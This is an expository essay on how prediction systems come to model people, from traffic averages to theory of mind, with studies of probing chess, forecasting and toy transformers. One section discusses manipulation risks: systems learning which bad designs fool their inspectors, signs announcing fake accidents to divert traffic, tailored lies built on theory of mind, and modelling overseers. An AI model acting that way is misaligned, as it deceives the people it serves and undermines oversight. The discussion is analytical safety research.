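To forecast Monday in the imaginary city, a level-4 model deletes the Old Bridge from the road map and keeps its weights. It can then predict which side streets will fill up, including ones that nobody in the data used as a detour. It may fail where ordinary driving leaves people's goals ambiguous. For example, drivers who avoid the tunnel might object to the extra nine minutes or to being underground, and their past routes could fit either explanation. If the city speeds up travel through the tunnel on Monday,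 the two explanations lead to different forecasts.

### Guessing what others will do

If all the displaced drivers choose the route that is usually quickest, they will jam the New Bridge. Some will foresee this and take another route. A level-5 model represents how many steps ahead people think about one another's choices.

In the classic experiment, everyone names a number between 0 and 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Economists call this a beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers tried to pick the faces that other readers would find prettiest. The usual explanation of how people play is *level-k thinking*. Its levels count steps of reasoning and are separate from the levels of the ladder. A zero-step player guesses at random, which gives an average of 50. A one-step player expects this and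 says 33, a two-step player expects 33 and says 22, and in general a k-step player says 50·(2/3)^k. With unlimited steps the answer is 0, which perfectly rational players would choose if they all knew that the others were rational too.

Real players stop well short of that. In experiments that the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, students' first guesses averaged about 37, and many were near 33 or 22. When the Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran the game in 2005, more than 19,000 people entered and the winning number was 21.6. A predictor that assumed perfect rationality would have been badly wrong both times. To predict the average, a level-5 model must include the proportion of people who take each number of steps, which can come only from data about people.

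In the imaginary city, zero-step drivers follow the detour signs to the New Bridge. One-step drivers expect everyone else to follow the signs, so they take the tunnel. Two-step drivers expect the tunnel to be crowded, so they take the New Bridge. If 20% of the 5,000 displaced drivers are zero-step, 50% one-step and 30% two-step, 2,500 will take each route. The logit model, which left out the jam, gave 3,000 for the New Bridge and 2,000 for the tunnel. The level-5 forecast will become less accurate as the closure continues, because drivers will learn how long each route takes and stop relying on guesses about each other. Nagel's students also changed their guesses with experience, moving towards 0 over repeated rounds.

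### One driver who has not heard

Ana normally takes the Old Bridge. She has been camping without a phone since Friday, and on Monday she will drive to the bridge, meet the barrier and turn round. None of the models so far can predict this, because they all assume that drivers know which crossings are open. A level-6 model keeps a person's beliefs separate from the facts and derives the person's actions from the beliefs:

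P(action) = Σ P(belief, desire | what the person has seen and done) × P(action | belief, desire)

The sum runs over every combination of belief and desire that the model considers. Such a model can predict who will turn up at the barrier. Its predictions are wrong when people do not act on what they believe, as when a driver who heard the news at breakfast still turns towards the Old Bridge out of habit.

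In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of simple artificial agents. One part of the network summarises an agent's past behaviour, another summarises its behaviour in the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict what it will do next. In the false-belief experiment, each agent had to reach a marked square in a maze and then collect its favourite object, but it could see only the five-by-five area around it. When it stepped on the square, the objects had a 10% chance of swapping places. If they swapped out of its sight, the agent carried on as though they had not moved.

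ToMnet received the whole maze as input, so it had to learn that agents act on what they have seen. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that it did, and that it passed a version of the Sally-Anne test. In the original test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look. Nobody had built into the network the idea that agents have beliefs, and in this experiment its training rewarded only correct predictions of behaviour. The result therefore supports the argument that learning to predict behaviour can produce models of humans, although the experiment tested this only with artificial agents.

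A later replication, published in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), casts some doubt on it. The researchers also obtained accurate predictions, but they thought the network had mostly learned to recognise patterns, since about 10% of its training data consisted of false-belief scenarios. Real traffic data would contain far fewer cases like Ana's.

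Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) tested the value of beliefs more directly in a successor study, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. They simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places and may wrongly believe that up to five of them are closed. Their network estimates what a pedestrian wants and which places the pedestrian believes are open, then predicts the destination from those estimates and the path so far. Because the beliefs are explicit, the researchers could edit them. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed halfway through a walk lowered its predicted probability by an average of 1.5 percentage points for pedestrians in the training data and 2.4 points for new ones. Replacing the pedestrian's desires had a much larger effect, raising the probability of the new kind of destination by about 14 to 34 points.

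Doering and colleagues also trained a version of the network that did not represent beliefs, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of the full model's. Representing beliefs barely improved prediction, even though the researchers had built this world so that false beliefs would change where people went. False beliefs were rare, and a pedestrian's path made the destination clearer as they walked. The network was also poor at detecting false beliefs, so a better one might gain more from representing beliefs.

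### Telling the levels apart

A model that represents people's beliefs and one that does not can predict ordinary data equally well, so accuracy on such data does not show which level a system has reached. A better test is to change something and see whether the predictions change correctly.

| Change | Lowest level that can handle it |
|---|---|
| The city raises the toll on the Old Bridge by 10% | 2 |
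| The Old Bridge closes | 3 |
| The drivers have to find their way across an unfamiliar city | 4 |
| The radio warns everyone of a jam on the New Bridge | 5 |
| One driver has not heard about the closure | 6 |

The lower levels differ in how well they predict people's response to a changed incentive, especially a new kind of incentive. If the city starts paying people to use the tunnel, an elasticity fitted to tolls on the Old Bridge doesn't help predict the response, but a choice model can use its estimate of how much people value money.

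Applying a model to a new setting tests whether it has learned why people choose as they do or only what they chose. TFResource, an online guide to travel forecasting, recommends models of individual choice partly because they represent causes and should therefore transfer better to other times and places. The taxi model can transfer to streets it has no record of because it learns drivers' preferences for types of road. It may transfer less well to other people. Ziebart and colleagues thought that ordinary drivers choose less efficient routes than taxi drivers do.

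The standard test for theory of mind is to predict what a person with a false belief will do, but a test-taker can pass it without modelling beliefs. According to *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), a test-taker could predict where Sally will look by assuming that people look for things where they last saw them. Similarly, assuming that drivers take the route they last took would be enough to predict that Ana will drive to the barrier. To rule this out, a tester could add a second driver with the same habits and the same camping trip, whose brother called on Sunday night to tell her about the closure. The simple rule predicts that both drivers will go to the Old Bridge, while a model of their beliefs predicts that only Ana will.

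All of these tests require the change to be new to the predictor. A table of past averages would pass the closure test if the Old Bridge had closed ten times before and the table had a column for those closures. It can be hard to establish that a change is new to a system trained on very large datasets.

### Whether a response function models people at all

Some would say that a price elasticity is only a curve, not a model of people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) offers a way to think about this by distinguishing three strategies for predicting what something will do. Taking the physical stance means calculating from the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming that the thing will work as designed, as most of us do with an alarm clock. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought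 to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly.

The case against counting level 2 is that a response function doesn't represent anyone's beliefs or wants. An analyst could fit the rule that traffic falls by 2.8% when the toll rises by 10% without knowing that the cars have drivers, and might use a formula of the same shape for water flowing through a valve.

The case in favour also draws on Dennett, who thought that the patterns we see from the intentional stance are real features of the world. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he ordered shares, by calculating the movement of every particle. They would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. An elasticity captures a pattern of that sort.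 When a toll rises, one driver takes the train, another shares a car and a third stays at home, all because they want to keep their money. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite Dennett for a similar view, that our models of other people should be judged by how useful they are for prediction and planning, not by how closely they match what goes on in people's brains. An elasticity counts as a simple model of people by that standard, because it is useful for predicting what they do.

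A level-2 predictor does not seem to take the intentional stance. The stance is a method of prediction, and a predictor that never derives an action from a want is not using it, even if people's wants explain why its formula works. Level 2 still counts as human modelling in the broad sense that includes averages. The intentional stance begins at level 3, where a model represents options as better or worse for the person choosing. Even there, the stance may be only a useful fiction. McFadden wrote in ACCESS Magazine that forecasts based on self-interest are often about right because people learn rules that keep them from acting plainly against their interests, not necessarily because they consciously maximise anything.

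### Which levels bear on manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant worried that people's approval would stop being evidence of good work, and that systems might manipulate people. Neither is a serious concern at Level 1.

The worry about approval can arise as early as level 2 if the people being modelled are the system's own inspectors. A response function relating a design's features to its chance of approval would show which bad designs tend to pass, without representing anyone's beliefs. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* explains why training would favour such knowledge. A system that has to predict what people will call a tree does best to learn the procedure they actually use, which a convincing fake can fool. The concept of a real tree, which people would arrive at after careful study, predicts their labels less accurately.

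Crude manipulation is also possible at level 2. Suppose the city tests two messages on its road signs and finds that "Tunnel clear" diverts 20% of drivers while "Accident on New Bridge" diverts 60%. A system that picks whichever message diverts more traffic will announce accidents that never happened. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* reports that language models can persuade people without planning how to change their mental states, so these models may already influence people without much insight into their minds.

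The higher levels make manipulation more flexible and more precise. A system that infers someone's goals can tell what would tempt them, and one that reasons strategically can better anticipate how its overseers will respond. Theory of mind is the most worrying, because it lets a system devise a new lie for a particular person, based on what that person has and hasn't seen. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), language models had to make characters in a simulated building believe certain things by sending them to rooms where they would see some things and miss others. The best current models could plan this, but they succeeded more often when the task involved no deception.

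A system could also learn about minds from people other than those it might deceive. Rabinowitz and colleagues distinguish the general theory of mind that ToMnet learns in training from what it infers about a particular agent after observing that agent briefly. ToMnet could apply the general theory to new agents. A predictor that reached level 6 by studying drivers might likewise start modelling its inspectors after seeing only a few of their decisions.

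## What trained predictors represent about the people behind the data

An optimal predictor must distinguish histories that lead to different futures. A trained network could do this in many ways, and its predictions alone often don't show which one it uses, so researchers examine what happens inside it. They have good evidence that small networks can track individual simulated agents, and that a network trained on human chess games estimates the players' strength. There is much less evidence that forecasting models represent people.

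### Probes and interventions

Suppose a network predicts bicycle counts on the Fremont Bridge, and a researcher wants to know whether it represents the cycling club's plans. For each input, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple formula for reading a fact from them. The researcher records the activations a on many days, notes whether the club rode (z = 1) or stayed at home (z = 0), and fits weights w and a constant c so that

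z ≈ w·a + c

The researcher then tries the formula on other days. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read.

A probe can be accurate even if the network learned nothing about the club. If the club rides every Sunday, the date already reveals when it rides, and even an untrained network passes on much of its input. A fair test therefore compares the probe's accuracy with that of a probe on a network with random weights, or of a model given the input directly.

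The network might also contain the information without using it. To find out, the researcher needs to do an *intervention* by changing the activations in the direction associated with a club ride and checking whether the predicted count rises as it should.

Both checks mattered for Toto, a model that forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as response times and disk usage. In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) found that a probe on Toto's activations was better at identifying how often a series was sampled than any model they trained on the raw input (0.77 against 0.63, where 1 is perfect). However, a model with only the raw input was far better at identifying how many series the input contained (0.96 against 0.47). When they blended in activations from series that were about to show sudden bursts, the probe's estimate of future bursts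 rose as intended, but Toto's forecasts did not consistently become burstier.

### Separate beliefs about separate agents

In 2024, Shai and colleagues found that small transformers (networks of the type behind most language models) can track a hidden process much as a statistician would. They simulated a machine with three hidden states that emits one of three letters at each step, and trained a transformer to predict the next letter. An observer who knows the machine's rules can't see its state, but can assign a probability to each state and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each letter x:

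new η = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Here η is the list of three probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances that the machine emits x while moving from one state to another. The list η is called a *belief state*, and the belief is the observer's, not the machine's.

The belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear probe recovered nearly the same fractal from the transformer's activations. When the researchers paired the sequences with the wrong belief states, the probe placed every point at the triangle's centre, so the fitting alone did not produce the fractal.

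People react to one another, so a case with several agents is more relevant. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that each have a few memory states. At each step, an agent receives a symbol, then emits a symbol and updates its memory with fixed probabilities. In the simplest case, there are two agents, and each one's output is the other's next input.

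If two people write to each other, and each letter depends on the writer's mood and the letters the writer has received, an observer who reads every letter can keep a separate estimate of each person's mood. Because the observer has read those letters too, learning more about one writer's mood would not help to guess the other's. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that this holds for their agents, provided that the agents' starting states are unrelated.

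Separate estimates also require fewer numbers. In the first experiment, one agent had three memory states and the other had two. The observer also had to track the second agent's latest action, which could take two values. A belief about every combination needs 3 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 11 numbers, whereas separate beliefs about each agent need only (3 − 1) + (2 × 2 − 1) = 5.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict both agents' symbols. Linear probes then recovered the correct belief about each agent from separate parts of the activations, with an R² of at least 0.992. R² is the share of the variation that the probe explains, so 1 is perfect. The result is less impressive than it looks because, when the agents swapped roles, probes on the untrained network already reached at least 0.83. That score was probably high because the sequences were only eight steps long and the latest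 symbols reveal a lot about an agent's state.

The interventions are stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief taken from another sequence and left its belief about the other agent unchanged. This closed about 98% of the gap, measured in log loss, between the network's original prediction and the one Bayes' rule gives for the edited beliefs. Partial edits produced predictions in between, close to those Bayes' rule gives for a partly changed belief. This suggests that the network computes its predictions from these beliefs instead of recalling memorised cases.

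The method did not always work. In two systems that included a different kind of agent, edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three of four cases. In the fourth, the edit left the prediction 41% further from the target than it was without the edit, and Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why.

To test larger groups, they arranged two to five agents in a ring, where each passed its output to the next. Each agent had nine combinations of memory state and latest action, so describing a belief about all N agents together takes up to 9ᴺ − 1 numbers, while separate beliefs take 8N. For five agents, that is 59,048 against 40. In practice the beliefs vary along fewer dimensions, but for five agents, capturing 95% of the variation in the combined belief would still take 124 dimensions, about eleven times as many as for separate beliefs. With three or more agents, the number of dimensions the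 network used was within one of the number for separate beliefs.

A predictor that receives only one agent's symbols may be unable to represent the two agents separately. If the observer reads only one correspondent's letters, a gloomy reply might come from the writer's own mood or from bad news in the unseen letter it answers, so the observer has to consider combinations of the two. In a system built to test this, the exact belief state needed 8 dimensions when both agents were visible and about 22 when either was hidden, even though the observer then had less information. The trained networks needed 16 dimensions on average with both agents visible and about 27 with one hidden, and the number rose in all ten comparisons.

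### From simulated agents to people

These results support the claim that training a network to predict data can lead it to represent the agents that produced the data, since nobody told the networks that the data came from separate agents. But the agents had at most five memory states, and the researchers knew exactly which beliefs to look for in the networks, which nobody knows for real people. The results also do not show theory of mind, because the networks represented the agents' states rather than what the agents believed or wanted.

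Separate representations seem most likely where a dataset records what each person did, as a message log does, rather than only a total, as a traffic counter does. A total combines everyone's actions and may depend very little on any one person. Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent but left the other's individual actions visible. They did not test totals, so their finding that hidden actions make the problem harder does not imply that crowds are harder to predict than individuals.

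There is also a mathematical reason for caution. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two observed series can be described as two agents reacting to each other. One can always split the probability of the next pair of values as

p(x, y | past) = p(y | past) × p(x | y, past)

The first factor can be described as an agent that produces y, and the second as an agent that replies with x. This description fits a conversation, but it also fits the water levels at two points on a river. How useful it is depends on how simple the two parts are. Finding an agent-like part inside a predictor therefore doesn't show that the part represents a person.

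### Skill in human chess games

Chess offers better evidence about real people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a language model to predict the next character in the move records of 16 million games that people had played online. The model started with no knowledge of the rules, but it learned to track the positions of the pieces and to estimate the players' skill.

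A linear probe on the trained network could tell players with an Elo rating below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights. Elo is the standard measure of chess strength. The advantage was smaller when the probe estimated exact ratings, with an average error of 150 points against 215, partly because most players in the data had similar ratings.

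Karvonen then added the high-skill direction to the model's activations or subtracted it from them, and had the model play against the chess program Stockfish at a weak setting.

| Starting position | Win rate, no change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the model predicts the moves of weak players, because only weak players would have reached such a position. Strengthening the model's representation of skill makes it predict better moves. This is a clear case of training for prediction producing a model of a person, since the next move depends on who is playing. However, the probe found only a single fact about the player's ability, which the model could represent without representing the player's plans or beliefs.

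Maia-2, another chess model, shows how a predictor can represent people's mistakes. It takes players' ratings as input and predicts what people with those ratings would play, including their errors. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether Maia-2 predicts a beginner's blunder because it has less information about the position when it imitates a beginner. Their probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, averaged about 96% accuracy, which barely changed with the rating given to the model.

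The researchers focused on positions where Maia-2 predicted a blunder for weak players but the best move for strong ones. They retrained only the model's last layer, which raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The model therefore contained the information needed for a good move even when it predicted a bad one. Similarly, a traffic predictor could represent the Old Bridge as closed and still predict that Ana will drive to it.

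The probes of Maia-2 tested for facts about the position, not for what a player would notice, so they don't show that the model represents what a beginner believes about the board. A learned rule about which mistakes are common at each rating could produce the same predictions.

### Signal shapes in forecasting models

Researchers studying models that forecast movement, prices or demand have mostly looked for properties of the signal rather than of the people behind it. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) studied three models that predict how road users will move, for use in self-driving cars. Probes could recover a road user's speed, acceleration and direction, and whether it was a pedestrian or a vehicle. Adding the corresponding vectors to the models' activations changed the predicted paths. The models' inputs already included speed and acceleration, though, and Taş and Wagner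 did not test for goals or beliefs. Representing a pedestrian's speed does not require modelling the pedestrian's decisions, since a model could represent a rolling ball's speed in the same way.

Other studies examine *number-only forecasters*, models trained on numerical series without text. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) decomposed the activations of one such model, Chronos, into 49,152 features and sorted them by their response to artificial signals. The categories were trends, seasonal cycles, sudden changes of level, frequency, volatility and noise. None concerned people, and 82.8% of the features fitted no category, so the study leaves open whether Chronos contains anything more specific about human behaviour.

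Mishra also removed 392 features one at a time, and the forecasts got worse every time. In the largest batch, removing each of 200 features did almost exactly the same damage, probably because the procedure also replaced the original activations with an imperfect reconstruction, which would harm the forecast whichever feature was missing. The results therefore don't prove that Chronos uses every feature tested.

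In *time2time*, Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claim about a human event, that the forecasting models Toto and Chronos have learned a concept of a market crash. They recorded the average and spread of the models' activations while the models processed share prices from the crashes of 2000, 2008 and 2020. When they rescaled activations from a calm period to have the same average and spread, the models forecast a fall, and the values from the 2000 crash produced the steepest one. They mention panic as part of what defines a crash.

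A control experiment in the same study suggests a simpler explanation. The researchers generated artificial crashes from a random walk with a downward drift, high volatility and occasional sudden drops. Transplanting the activations from these series into a calm period also produced forecasts of a fall, which grew steeper as the artificial crash became more severe. The random walk doesn't simulate investors or panic, so the experiments show only that the models represent what a crash looks like on a chart. That may be enough to forecast the next few weeks, but it models people only in the sense that their behaviour shaped the real crashes.

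Even a well-represented property may have little effect on a forecast. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested nine forecasters, including recent versions of Chronos and TimesFM, on pairs of artificial series that differed in one property, such as the slope of a trend. In 42 of 63 cases, probes recovered the property almost as well as a statistical reference that was given the formula behind the series. But the median change in the forecast was only 0.46 of the change implied by the reference, and three models' forecasts moved in the wrong direction when the slope changed. *EIDOS* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Chronos-2 and Moirai2, whose forecasts stayed largely flat when researchers added the directions for trend or periodicity to the models' activations. If a probe found investor sentiment in such a model, researchers would still have to show that the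 forecast depended on it.

### A "human factor" in the residuals

*HINTS* (Jhin and Park, 2026) describes a method for extracting human influence from numbers alone. It first splits each time series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a *residual*, which is whatever remains. Jhin and Park think the residual, which forecasters often treat as noise, contains traces of herding, delayed reactions and changes of mood.

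To extract these traces they use a model of how opinions spread, named after Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen. In the original model, each person i has a fixed private opinion sᵢ and expresses an opinion zᵢ that also depends on what others express:

zᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ)·sᵢ

The weight wᵢⱼ is person j's influence on person i, and λᵢ measures how easily person i is swayed.

HINTS replaces the people with data series, such as the readings of different road sensors. A small network turns the residual Rᵢ of each series into a "human factor" Ĥᵢ. Training pushes this factor towards a target:

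Hᵢ(t) = β·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ mⱼ(t−1) + δ·mᵢ(t−1) + (1 − β − δ)·Bᵢ(t)

Here mⱼ is a weighted average of series j's residual and its human factor, wᵢⱼ depends on how strongly series i and j are correlated, and Bᵢ is a moving average of series i's recent residuals. The three terms stand for social influence, memory and bias. A second network uses the human factor to select which parts of the original series to amplify, then passes the result to an ordinary forecasting model.

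Jhin and Park added HINTS to three forecasting models, and the average squared error fell for all of them. The traffic figures below are for one of the four road networks they tested.

| Data | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeMixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic speeds | 12.3% | 20.7% | 28.9% |
| Exchange rates | 12.7% | 6.3% | 9.9% |
| Reported influenza-like illness | 2.4% | 7.2% | 32.6% |

These gains suggest that the residuals contain something predictable, but not that it is human. According to Jhin and Park, the network that extracts the human factor can be a single linear layer. If that layer acts on one value at a time, as their formula suggests, the factor is the residual multiplied by a constant, with another constant added. It would then contain everything in the residual, including the effects of storms and faulty sensors. The target equation does not separate out the human part either,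 because it only combines recent values of correlated series and could also be applied to river levels. Jhin and Park say they use the opinion model only to impose a suitable structure, not to measure human psychology directly.

The illness data also fit the label poorly. Jhin and Park expected behaviour to matter less there, yet the largest gain in the table is for illness. If behaviour does matter for illness, because influenza spreads when people mix, then all of their datasets depend on human behaviour and none can show what the method does without it. The gain is also less striking than it seems, because TimeMixer did poorly on illness to begin with. HINTS reduced its average squared error from 1.80 to 1.21, about the same as the 1.22 that PatchTST achieved without HINTS.

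Jhin and Park also removed parts of the opinion equation, and errors rose. With the whole equation gone, the squared error on the traffic data was 0.385 and the absolute error was 0.402, the same as for plain TimeMixer. This version seems to have lost all the benefit of the added module, so the comparison does not show that an equation about opinions works better than any other way of smoothing correlated residuals.

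A fairer test would train the same module with a neutral smoothing equation and try both versions on data that people do not affect, such as seismic readings. If the opinion equation helped only on data that people affect, the label would be more plausible. Researchers could also check whether the factor predicts people's reports about themselves, such as investors' survey answers, better than the raw residual does.

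## When people can be treated as noise

Forecasters are often right to treat a residual as noise, even when people cause all of it. *Noise* is variation that a predictor leaves unexplained and describes only by its size and distribution. Human decisions, like those of the cyclists on the Fremont Bridge, may be treated as noise because they cancel out in the total or because the data do not reveal them in advance. For example, a million shoppers' choices could each be easy to predict but not worth predicting one by one if they cancel out. A single minister's decision could have a very large effect, yet the data might not reveal it beforehand.

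### Independent choices cancel

Suppose that N households each use an amount of electricity Xᵢ that varies with standard deviation σ, and that any two households have correlation ρ. The variance of their total is the sum of all the variances and covariances:

Var(total) = Σ Var(Xᵢ) + Σ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

The second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different households. There are N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², so

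Var(total) = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ²·(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If a million households each have a standard deviation of 1 kW and vary independently, ρ is zero and their total demand has a standard deviation of 1,000 kW, or 1 MW. If the average household uses 1 kW, total demand is about 1,000 MW, so that standard deviation is 0.1% of the total. Perfect knowledge of every household's plans could therefore reduce a predictor's typical error by only 1 MW.

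If ρ is 0.01, the standard deviation of the total is about 100 MW, or a tenth of demand. Comparing two households would not reveal so weak a correlation, because one household's use would explain only 0.01% of the variance in the other's. But it makes the total for a million households vary by the same percentage as the total for 100 independent ones. Adding more households hardly reduces that percentage, because the standard deviation of average use per household never falls below σ√ρ, which here is 0.1 kW.

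Correlation between people's choices matters only if it remains after the predictor has used the information it has. Most households use more electricity at six in the evening than at four in the morning, but a predictor can account for that if it knows the time. The formula should therefore describe departures from the forecast. These departures can also be negatively correlated, which makes the total vary less than it would if people chose independently. For example, if 10,000 people want 5,000 concert tickets, attendance will be 5,000 even though luck may decide who gets a ticket.

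### Callers at a telephone exchange

Telephone engineers built a successful theory on treating callers as noise. In 1909 Agner Krarup Erlang, a mathematician at the Copenhagen Telephone Company, showed that calls arriving at random follow the Poisson distribution. Suppose each of n subscribers has a small chance λ/n of making a call in a given minute, independently of the others. The probability of exactly k calls is

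[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] · (λ/n)^k · (1 − λ/n)^(n−k)

As n grows while the average number of calls λ stays the same, this approaches

P(k calls) = λ^k · exp(−λ) / k!

The callers need not behave randomly. One might ring her sister every fourth day and another his broker every ninth. If callers keep their schedules independently and each makes a tiny share of the calls, the combined calls over a short period are close to a Poisson process. In such a process, calls arrive at a steady average rate, and the timing of past calls does not help to predict when the next will come. The Palm–Khintchine theorem states this result precisely. Although each caller has a reason to call, knowing those reasons does not help to predict the total.

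In 1917 Erlang published a formula for the number of lines an exchange needs. Let A be the average number of calls that would be in progress if there were always a free line. With c lines, the share of calls that find every line busy is

B = (A^c / c!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^c / c!)

To turn away fewer than 1% of calls, an exchange needs 18 lines when the traffic, A, is 10, and 117 lines when A is 100. Ten times the traffic requires only 6.5 times the lines, because random variation grows with the square root of the traffic.

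Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, mention Erlang's formula as an example of a model that treats human activity as random. The formula does include a model of people, but only a level-1 model, since its traffic input, A, is the average rate of calls multiplied by their average length.

### Common shocks

After an earthquake Erlang's formula fails, because everyone tries to call at once. An event that moves many people's choices in the same direction at once is a *common shock*. Its effect is easiest to see by splitting each household's electricity use into three parts:

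Xᵢ = μ + C + eᵢ

Here μ is the average, C is a shock that every household shares, and eᵢ is the part specific to household i. If C has variance ρσ² and the household-specific parts are independent, each with variance (1 − ρ)σ², any two households have correlation ρ, as before.

When ρ is 0.01, the private parts account for 99% of the variation in each household but contribute only about 1 MW to the variation in the total. The shared part accounts for the other 1% and contributes 100 MW. A predictor therefore gains more from learning about the individual household when forecasting one household, but more from learning what affects all households when forecasting the total.

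Whether that requires a detailed human model depends on C. If C is a cold front, a weather forecast and a response function are enough. If C is a break in a television programme, when millions of viewers put the kettle on, the broadcaster's schedule gives most of the warning. Prediction is harder when people are the source of the shock. If a rumour of a petrol shortage sends a few drivers to fill their tanks, the queues may persuade others to join them. The correlation then comes from what drivers believe about one another, and it can rise from almost nothing within hours. A predictor that estimated ρ in quiet months would give far too narrow a range.

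Forecasters can check whether they have missed a common shock by comparing a count's variance with its mean, since the two are equal in a Poisson distribution. If an average of 400 bicycles cross a bridge between 8 and 9 a.m. on similar mornings, independent riders would produce a standard deviation of 20. If the observed standard deviation is 60, the variance is nine times the mean, so the riders probably share some influence that the forecast leaves out, which could as easily be drizzle as something social.

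### Six years ahead in a child's life

Individual differences cannot cancel out when the target is a single person or family. A predictor may still have to treat much of their behaviour as noise, because the data contain too little information about what they will do.

The best-known evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a study that followed children born in large American cities around 2000 and interviewed them, their parents and their teachers. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9. They also gave the teams six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and asked them to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

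The organisers scored predictions by R², where guessing the average for everyone gets about 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. They were between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes: the child's perseverance, eviction, a carer's layoff and a carer's job training. With a score of 0.19, the typical error is only 10% smaller than with guessing the average.

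A regression with four variables predicted nearly as well as the best entries. Three described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or a close proxy. The teams used very different methods but tended to make large errors on the same families, especially those whose outcomes were far from average.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, later looked for the reasons. They split the squared error of a predictor f into two parts:

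E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²]

The first term on the right is *irreducible error*, the variation among people whose recorded data are identical. The second is *learning error*, the gap between the trained predictor's forecasts and the best forecasts the data allow.

The researchers then interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose child's grades were far from the best model's prediction. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. That term he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. Another child, Lola, did much better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when she was small, help that the survey had not recorded.

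A survey at age 9 could have asked about Lola's neighbours, but it could not have recorded Charles's term in the basement. Asking more questions would reduce the irreducible error but might increase the learning error. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even a linear model with 1,000 variables and all their pairwise interactions would have 500,500 parameters, and the teams had only 2,121 families to learn from.

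The low scores therefore do not prove that lives are inherently unpredictable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that low scores would justify that conclusion if the models were diverse enough, the dataset was large enough, and the relevant features were measured. The Challenge had varied models, but its dataset was too small, lacked relevant features, or both.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) got similar results in a much larger exercise on the same families, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. They tried up to 15,160 models on each of 484 outcomes. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain in R² over a single-variable regression was 0.01. The most predictable outcomes were mostly those that change slowly or predictably,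 such as height, household income and whether the child's parents were married to each other. The researchers used standard methods and leave open whether newer ones would do better.

In one comparison, a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large government register, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. A decision that is noise in one dataset can therefore be predictable from another that records people's plans.

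### Groups and their members

Predictions can be good for groups even when they are poor for individuals. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports that social and demographic characteristics explain less than 2% of the variation in how long people born in the same period live, although the gaps between groups are large.

A group's average lifespan can be predictable even when knowing someone's group barely helps predict their own lifespan. Suppose half of a population lives for 78 years on average and the other half for 82, with a standard deviation of 15 years within each half. The variance between the halves is 4 and the variance within them is 225, so knowing which half someone belongs to explains only 1.7% of the variation. Yet an insurer with 10,000 clients from each half could predict the average lifespan of each set of clients to within a few months. This relies on the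 clients' deaths being roughly independent, which they would not be in a pandemic.

### Why movement looks 93% predictable

Song and colleagues seem to contradict this pessimism about individuals. They used three months of phone records to identify the mast nearest to each of 45,000 mobile phone users in each hour. Each mast covered about 3 square kilometres on average. They found that human movement is potentially 93% predictable.

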